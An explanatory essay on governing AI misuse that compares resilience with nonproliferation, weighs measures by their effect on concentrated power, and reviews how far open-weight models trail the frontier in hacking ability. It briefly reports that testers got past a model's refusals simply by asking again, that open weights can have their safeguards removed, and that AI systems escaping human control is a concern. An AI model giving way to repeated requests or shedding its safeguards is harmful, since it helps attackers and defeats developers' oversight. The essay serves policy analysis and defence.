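# How governance of AI misuse can build societal resilience without concentrating power

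## What misuse, resilience and concentrated power mean

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, for example through a cyberattack, a biological attack or fraud. Governments and AI companies try to reduce that harm by watching for misuse, restricting who can use capable models, hardening likely targets and keeping backups in case an attack succeeds. These measures can build societal resilience, which is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Some of them also concentrate power by shifting control over others towards a few people or bodies, in government or business, whom nobody else can effectively check. A company that reads its users' messages to catch a terrorist can also read them for other reasons, and an official who can order a dangerous model offline can also remove one that only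 embarrasses the government.

### Misuse by small actors and misuse by the powerful

AI misuse includes having a language model write spear phishing emails (messages tailored to trick one particular recipient) for breaking into a company's network, getting a model to coach someone without laboratory training through making and releasing a pathogen, and using a generated voice to pose as a bank and defraud its customers. The evidence for these is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although systematic data on their frequency and severity remain scarce. On cyberattacks, it cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools. The evidence for biological misuse is more indirect.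 Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Most of the people in these examples act alone or in small groups. Dario Amodei (2026) separates their "misuse for destruction" from "misuse for seizing power", which he expects mainly from governments and other established actors, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

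Amodei's argument about destruction is that few people have so far had both the ability and the motive. Those able to make a biological weapon have mostly had long training, a good career and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill at random have mostly lacked the skill. The exceptions he names are Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But neither used a contagious agent. A model that could guide an average person through weeks of work, correcting mistakes along the way, would give the skill to people who already have the motive. Anthropic itself estimated that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

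Amodei thinks the best objection is that few disturbed people would spend months on a weapon that might infect them and is hard to aim at specific targets. He accepts that this could hold for a while, but replies that the motive has to arise only once.

Amodei worries more about the seizure of power. An autocrat today depends on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse the worst orders. Autonomous weapons would remove that limit, and an AI system that could read a whole country's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

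A policy aimed at one kind of misuse can make another easier. Restricting public access to a capable model keeps it from lone attackers, but leaves it with agencies and companies that could use it to seize power.

### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable account of what resilience to AI would involve. It describes a chain of events that starts when a developer creates a capability and the capability spreads to users. Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use has an initial harmful result, and that result leads to wider damage. Measures that act on the first two links change which AI exists and who has it. For example, a company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests or release it in stages. Adaptation takes the spread of AI as given and acts on the later links.

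Adaptation comes in three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

Bernardi and colleagues apply this to election manipulation. The misuse is producing synthetic media, such as a fake recording of a candidate, and perhaps tailoring it to individual voters. The first harm is that voters believe something false, such as the wrong date or place for voting. The wider damage is an election result that differs from what voters wanted, and a loss of trust in elections generally. Once people believe that nobody can tell real recordings from fakes, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

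For avoidance, governments can make election interference a crime, and social media platforms can ask for "proof of humanity" before anyone opens an account, to make it harder to run large numbers of bots. Defence includes public awareness campaigns, records that trace a photograph from the camera through each edit, and detection tools that let platforms label or remove AI-generated content. Remedy means open and impartial investigations and, in extreme cases with robust evidence, a rerun of the election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections.

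No society can fix such a list in advance, because the models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks. For an election, that means working out who could use which tools against which voters, with evidence from tests of new models, from data on how people use them, and from reports of past incidents.
2. Find possible responses and compare them, counting their cost and their effect on legitimate activity (satire, for example, or ordinary campaigning).
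3. Put the chosen responses in place, measure whether they work, and start again.

Resilience, in their usage, is a society's capacity to keep carrying out this cycle. The everyday meaning is broader and also covers things like a hospital's backup generator, which is there because somebody went through the steps. The difficulty is carrying out the cycle quickly enough. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. For AI, the time available is what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's appearance in frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and its wide availability.

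Bernardi and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the framework, not to endorse particular measures. Their categories sort measures by when they act on a harm and don't address who gains control from them. A law against election interference gives prosecutors some say over political speech, which is why the paper makes it subject to free-speech requirements. Detection tools give platforms a say over what voters see. The power to annul a vote by alleging AI manipulation would be very dangerous for a government to hold if it had just lost, and it would be much safer to let an independent court decide.

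### Anticipation, the vulnerable world and d/acc

The debate over whether to prevent harm or recover from it predates today's AI models. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means coping with dangers after they have appeared and learning from them. For example, a ban on certain medicines is anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

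Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from a free-market advocacy group, his reason was that many serious risks, perhaps most, come as surprises. A central planner cannot ban what nobody has foreseen. But Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and that exception matters a lot for AI misuse, because a society can learn from an error only if it survives it.

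In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The method would leak or other scientists would rediscover it, the materials are everywhere, and some people would use the bomb whatever the punishment.

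Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

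Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any threat. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and civilisation would not survive if each of them destroyed a city. He finds that milder remedies work only in some cases. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the idea, controlling materials doesn't help if they are already everywhere, and deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die. He concludes that a general solution would need preventive policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It would also need global governance, partly because a single state that declined to police its citizens would endanger everybody else.

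Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the feed in real time. When it flags something suspicious, officers in monitoring stations step in. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, a world government could watch the entire population for less than 1% of world output.

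Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system, because building it would take many years and the warning might last only hours or days. But a system kept on standby has its own danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The system might serve honest officials for years and then pass to someone who uses it against the public.

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks of mass surveillance and world government. He claims to have found one reason in their favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the unknown probability that the hypothesis is true. For the near term, he suggests partial measures such as tracking key laboratory equipment and tightening know-your-customer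 checks in biotechnology, which require suppliers to establish who is buying.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distrusts remedies that depend on a central authority being trustworthy. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), as quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, he criticised plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His alternative is d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, asks developers to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He imagines a city responding to a new pandemic with filtered indoor air, pocket devices that detect the virus, and open-source instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility, none of which requires officials to monitor people.

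Buterin argues that the two conditions support each other. Decentralised and democratic societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects either catastrophe or a protector who stays in power permanently where attack is easy. People who care only about decentralisation, and spread powerful tools without considering how they help attackers, may therefore end up with the kind of permanent ruler they wanted to avoid. Buterin responds to the freedom tag by arguing that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air, and the still disputed possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic.

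One of two serious difficulties with this is time. Critics in the AI safety community told Buterin that defensive technology might take half a century, while dangerous AI might arrive in a few years. He found this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay and responded by proposing legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause industrial AI hardware.

The other difficulty is biology. Amodei observes that a pathogen spreads on its own, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He supports work on air disinfection and faster vaccines but expects safeguards on the models themselves to remain the main protection until the balance shifts towards defence. He is more hopeful that defence can keep up with cyberattacks. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom's argument and Buterin's is therefore about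 how far and how fast defence can improve, a factual question whose answer may well differ between threats.

### Three places where power can gather

Buterin's "centre" could be the executive branch of a government, a small number of AI companies, or an alliance of the two.

The executive already has legal authority and armed force. In a democracy, the law restrains it, and so does the need for many people to carry out repression. Amodei fears that AI tools would need very few people to operate them. In his American example, the government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He suggests that oversight of the most powerful systems may have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

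AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but they have large datacentres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control these companies, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. A licensing rule that left only a few firms able to offer capable models would reduce misuse by outsiders but increase the power of those firms.

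In an alliance between an AI company and a state, the company supplies the model and the records of what people ask it, and the state supplies the power to compel and punish. Amodei considers some connection necessary, and Anthropic provides AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, but he wants the connection to have limits. Buterin worries about governments and businesses quietly cooperating to shut people out of a service, much as banks have closed the accounts of customers they regard as risky. Such an informal arrangement may be harder to challenge than a law or a company's published policy, because the person it affects may never learn that the state was involved.

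### Identity checks for every user

Suppose a law required AI companies to verify the identity of everyone who uses their models. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this would be avoidance, and a broader form than the proof of humanity they mention for social media accounts. A person banned for trying to make a weapon could not simply return under another name, and a fraudster would know that the police could trace him. The rule would do little against an attacker who expects to die or uses a stolen identity. It would also miss anyone who uses their own hardware to run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the trained parameters.

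The same law would create a register linking people's names to the questions they ask, including those about illness, politics and the government. The executive branch could search it for dissidents. A company could use it to influence the people it knows most about, and the two together could cut someone off from a tool they need for work. Buterin lists identity checks and surveillance among the harmful side effects he wants liability rules to avoid.

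Engineers can reduce this danger to some extent. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods that let a person prove one fact, such as that they are human, without revealing anything else. Buterin counts their use in government identity documents as progress. Such a proof would keep out bots, but it would hide an attacker's name from investigators along with everyone else's. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates and each decision-maker sees only what they legitimately need. Applied to a sealed register of users, this would let investigators trace an attacker, as long as the parties who hold the keys stay independent of the government and of one another.

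## Choosing between restricting access and preparing for spread

Identity checks and most other controls that a developer applies stop working once someone has their own copy of a model's weights (the trained parameters). Anyone planning measures against AI misuse therefore has to choose early between two strategies. The first, nonproliferation, is to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands for as long as possible. The second is to assume that the capability will spread and use the time before it does to strengthen society's defences.

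Most people in this debate want to both restrict access and prepare for spread, to some degree. They disagree about how long restrictions can last and how much control over chips, models and users a government would need to maintain them.

### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for treating dangerous AI much as governments treat the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Among technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, they would let those that favour defenders spread freely and limit the spread of those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to restrict technologies that favour attackers but do only local harm.

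In their view, models that can help someone make a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure meet both conditions. A pathogen copies itself while researchers look for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Infrastructure operators have to close every software flaw, since an attacker needs only one. But they leave flaws open for years, a problem called "patch lag", because the plant can't stop for an update, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version.

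Their nonproliferation programme has three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where the high-end AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit datacentres to check that the chips were still there. New firmware (the code closest to the hardware) could let a chip estimate its own location from signal delays, and shut it down if someone moved it to the wrong country or its authorisation lapsed.
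- Information security means protecting model weights from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. They think stopping a superpower's spies is implausible, and they worry more about the public release of weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.
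- AI security means safeguards on the models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and give virologists and similar researchers fuller access after a know-your-customer check. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified.

The emphasis on chips comes from a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count, unlike algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any single layer to be perfect, and they would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than require a licence to develop models. But some layers would still create new powers. For example, requiring chips to get regular permission from a central authority would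 make them less useful to smugglers, but the authority could also switch off a lawful owner's chips.

### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the premises: that AI could soon make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that society can't yet reliably prevent them, and that one success could be a catastrophe. She rejects the conclusion that only a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime can manage the danger.

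Her argument depends on two cost trends. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any particular level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever models are the most capable at the time, so a regulator can concentrate on a few companies with enormous datacentres. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to any model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, however old or small the model is. The regulator might begin with the same few companies, but as the cost of reproducing that ability falls, it also has to cover smaller companies, then university laboratories, and eventually people with a good computer at home.

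Controls on misuse need to target a fixed level of capability, because a model that can guide someone through making smallpox is just as dangerous after a better model appears. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where building one takes less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors would watch mines and enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

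Toner wrote that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a shorter lag for models that fit on consumer graphics cards, which match the performance of frontier models within a year.

But a laptop can run a capable model only if somebody has trained it and published the weights, or a thief has leaked them. If every developer near the frontier kept its weights private, an attacker would have to train a model from scratch or break into a company, and the capability would spread more slowly than the laptop comparison suggests. This is the best argument for the ban on releasing expert-level virology models, which would bind only a few developers and wouldn't require anyone to inspect laptops. Those developers are in rival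 countries, though. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so an American rule alone would achieve little. More developers would also have to agree as training became cheaper.

Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare before it ends. For cyberattacks, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for economy-wide recovery from an attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these examples to show the rough scale of work she has in mind.

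Restrictions still have a place in this strategy. Toner values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, because it lengthens the buffer. She is also more hopeful about chip export controls when they aim to limit how many players can build frontier-scale computing clusters. She doesn't extend her argument to the danger of humans losing control of AI systems, which society has no comparable experience of adapting to.

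### One chokepoint or many defences

A chokepoint is a step, supplier or input that an activity depends on and where someone can check or stop it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If the main defence is keeping models scarce, one technical advance that makes training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

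Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and even then it took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no equivalent material. The core methods are public, and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. To prevent spread, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to capable models over the internet, which would mean licences and continuing authority over what developers may release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers' travel. Without such limits, they expect the demands to escalate as models improve.

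They also see that restriction tempts governments because the executive can impose it alone, on a handful of companies. Resilience requires polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies each do some of the work, and American government in particular has been bad at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, as they more or less admit, because it can't help a society that fails to prepare.

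Their main historical example is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping. The example shows how far a government may go to control a general-purpose technology, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues, whose test would also let encryption spread freely. Encryption mostly protects people, which makes it a different case from a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen.

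Automated tools for finding software flaws are a closer comparison. They have long outperformed humans, anyone can download them, and they became core tools for defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was more vulnerable than this suggests, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

*Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt controls on models. The paper comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They describe ways to make AI more capable without a better underlying model. One is to use more computing power on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Another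 is to improve the software around the model, such as tools and arrangements that let several copies work together. Once somebody works out a good arrangement, others can freely reuse it. An attacker without access to the newest models could therefore close part of the gap that restricting them was meant to preserve.

### How far open-weight models trail

The adaptation buffer depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to catch up. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers identified the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks,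 whose questions their developers can't practise on, and because leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Testers gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and on the long attack it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It was further behind on the long attack, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even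 when it was released. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so it had narrowed.

Later figures are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Barry's method differed from AISI's, so the higher number doesn't mean that the gap had widened again. In a general comparison that December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

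A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, rated Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. By November the difference looked smaller, at least in one test. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report, the evaluation company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight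 DeepSeek model met 73%. The difference was wider on the harder network, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of the time available to prepare for cyberattacks. AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and the time available for biological misuse could be quite different.

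### A worked example

Suppose a closed frontier model gains a new hacking ability, and hospitals and power companies need 12 months to defend themselves against it. They are exposed for those 12 months minus any head start, the lag before open-weight models catch up, and any delay that developers add before publishing the weights of a comparable model. The example is hypothetical except for the lag, which has been measured at 4 to 7 months.

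| Policy | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts when the capability appears | 8 months exposed | 5 months exposed |
| The same, with a 3-month release delay | 5 months exposed | 2 months exposed |
| Work starts 6 months earlier, no delay | 2 months exposed | 1 month to spare |
| Work starts 6 months earlier, with a 3-month delay | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |

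Delaying a model's release by a month gives defenders as much extra time to prepare as starting their work a month earlier. But a delay deprives everyone of the model, including people who would not misuse it, and it works only if every developer able to publish an equivalent model also waits. Starting early restricts nobody, though it takes money and effort, some of which will go to threats that arrive late or not at all.

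Starting early also requires anticipating the capability, which Toner thinks is sometimes possible. OpenAI reported in the system card for its Deep Research tool, which covers the tool's safety tests, that several biology tests showed its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She argues that the buffer for that capability had already begun and that preparation should have started.

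The arithmetic leaves out several factors. Organisations finish their defences at different times, so a hospital that finishes in month three is safer from then on. An attacker may also get the capability before any open release, by stealing the weights or using prompts that bypass a closed model's safeguards. And a month of exposure to a new pathogen is far worse than a month of exposure to website defacement.

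### Where preparation is weakest

Toner worries most about very fast progress. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete by the time a human would need. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months. If both rates held, then by the end of a 12-month defence programme, the best closed models would manage tasks about four times as long as they could at the start. Open-weight models would manage tasks about twice as long as the best closed models could at the start, so defenders would face a greater threat than the one they had prepared for. Toner says that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she wouldn't much like society's chances.

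Weights that are already public can also become more dangerous. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Italian website noze, quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the initial stage. A lone attacker couldn't easily match a well-equipped laboratory like Z.ai, but other laboratories could, so a test on the day of release can't establish how capable a set of weights could eventually become.

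Cheap attacks are a different problem, because an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts needs only a small chance of success in each. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The speed of attacks makes this worse. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The result suggests that publishing a fix can expose users to attack before they receive it, even in browsers, which Hendrycks and colleagues had cited as software that frequent updates protect fairly well.

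Repairing software flaws takes people as well as software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that he says marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet. He may be right, but a working system can still run out of staff. An AI model can search for flaws all night and find them faster than a hospital's two technicians can install patches.

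Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack with a model's help still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and that society can intervene at each of those steps without controlling AI. This gives defenders chances they don't have against a cyberattack. But if someone releases a contagious pathogen, it may spread before anyone notices, and remedies that begin then will come late. Preparation therefore has to work mostly before the attack, so missing a deadline does much more harm.

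Releasing weights is also irreversible. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model's safeguards can fix them, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI notes that an open-weight developer permanently loses these options, since anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's few refusals by asking again. Because a mistaken release may do harm for years, while an unnecessary delay deprives the public of some months of use, developers have good reason to test before publishing and to wait when the results are unclear. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because another developer will probably reach the same level, and because permanence also has the benefit that no company or government can take an open-weight model away from the people who depend on it.

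Some countries can't adapt within any likely buffer. Published weights reach every country on the same day, whatever the state of its hospitals and power grid. If a country in the worked example needed 24 months instead of 12, it would be exposed for 17 to 20 months, and a three-month delay would reduce that only to 14 to 17. For such a country, the most useful preparation may be work done elsewhere that reaches it automatically, such as safer default settings in common software. Holding a model back until the slowest country was ready would amount to the indefinite restriction that Toner thinks unworkable. People in that country would also have to wait for a useful tool because companies and officials they had no say in choosing had decided to withhold it.

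### When a temporary restriction is justified

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should restrict any capability that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, whether or not anybody uses the time gained to prepare. This implies that the restriction would become unnecessary only if defence overtook attack or the possible harm stopped being catastrophic. They doubt that defence will win easily, and cite America's Cold War missile shield, which never made nuclear weapons obsolete despite heavy spending.

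Toner would accept a limited delay, as long as defenders use the time it gives them. She has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something similar: a delay of a year or two before open release, better protection against theft, and time for defenders to act first. They often expect AI to progress so quickly that longer restrictions wouldn't matter, and they worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. She thinks they should say so, because otherwise onlookers hear a case for permanent surveillance.

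Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger case for restricting access to advanced systems, though they accept that it might help in the short run. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time. They want stronger justification the more a measure acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan could probably all accept delaying the release of an open-weight model by some months if tests suggested it could help novices make a pathogen. They would disagree about what to do if the delay ended before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to extend it. Toner would probably allow a short extension if work on the defences was under way, and Kapoor and Narayanan would ask why the government hadn't done that work.

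For cyberattacks, the measured lags favour Toner's approach. A lag of a few months is too short to rely on, but defenders can use it to prepare, and many of the defences are useful whether or not the attacker has AI. The case for a longer delay is stronger in biology, where one failure could kill far more people and a ban on publishing a narrow class of models would leave most users unaffected. Even in biology, a longer delay would need the agreement of the Chinese developers who now publish most of the leading open-weight models.

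## Testing a measure for resilience and for its effect on power

Anyone judging a measure against AI misuse needs two tests, one for its effect on the harm and one for its effect on who controls whom. For example, a law could make developers wait three months before publishing a model's weights, or it could let an official decide case by case which models the public may have. If the official also imposes a three-month wait, hospitals and power companies get the same extra time, but the official gains a power over publishers that nobody holds under the fixed rule. It helps to keep the two results separate, because a large fall in fraud could outweigh a dangerous new power in a combined score.

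### What to ask about resilience

The resilience test starts with naming the harm a measure is meant to reduce, because "reducing AI risk" is too vague to check. For example, a researcher could test whether a filter that blocks questions about pathogens reduces the number of novices who get useful help from one company's model. The same filter would not protect a hospital's unpatched computers from attack.

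The test should next establish how much the measure reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud and 800 of their owners carry on with another company's model, it has stopped at most 200 fraudsters. Counts of blocked requests and banned users are therefore a poor guide to how much harm was prevented if attackers can easily go elsewhere.

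A measure also needs to work against models outside the regulator's reach, such as an open-weight model from another country or a stolen copy of a closed one. A software patch protects a hospital whichever model the attacker used, but an account ban doesn't stop someone who can run a model without an account. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months in hacking ability, a measure that covers only closed models may lose much of its value against a given attack within a year.

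Every measure fails sometimes, so it helps to ask in advance who would notice, what other defences would remain, and whether the failure would itself do harm. If a filter misses a request, nobody may find out until the attack, whereas a hospital that practises restoring its records discovers the problem during the practice. A thief who copies a register of AI users can harm the people the register was meant to protect. Several defences may also fail from one shared cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If a company uses the same model to screen requests, check answers and review accounts, one trick might defeat all three.

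### Measuring a country's resilience

Tests of a model show what it can do, but the same model could do far more damage in one country than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this difference by dividing a society's condition into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Coping capacity is what a society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity consists of policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

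Nobody can observe these capacities directly, so the assessor chooses indicators to stand in for them. Gandhi and colleagues tried this for Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The table shows some of their findings.

| Capacity | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | Incidents at 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
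| Coping capacity | A score of 61.1% for the health supply chain, including stockpiles (15th in the world) | 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub (19th in the world) |
| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA before sale | 15% of government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024 |

The trial identified some sensible improvements, including larger stockpiles, DNA screening and better security in government. But it could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an adequate level for any indicator, collected the same data for other countries or attempted an overall score.

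Many of their sources were rankings, which compare countries with one another, so even a top-ranked country can be poorly prepared. Australia came second in the world on dual-use research and responsible science with a score of 50%. The Global Health Security Index ranked Australia's healthcare capacity fifth, although the country has little more than half the OECD average of hospital beds. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, while 85% of Australian government entities fell short of their own requirements. Direct measures, such as the number of hospital beds, are more useful to someone planning a defence because they identify something a government could fix.

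Some indicators are also indirect. GitHub accounts stand in for cybersecurity staff, though most programmers don't work in security, and infant mortality stands in for the population's general health. Assessors don't know how much weight to give each indicator, and there is little evidence yet about which of the things measured would reduce the damage from AI misuse. Gandhi and colleagues therefore describe the framework as a preliminary input to other assessments.

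It can still help test an argument about a particular measure. A government that proposes a cybersecurity programme could say which indicator it expects to change, by how much and by when. For example, outsiders could check a claim that the programme would raise the share of compliant government entities from 15% to 60% in two years. They would also need to check whether compliance made systems harder to attack, since officials can satisfy a checklist without improving security much.

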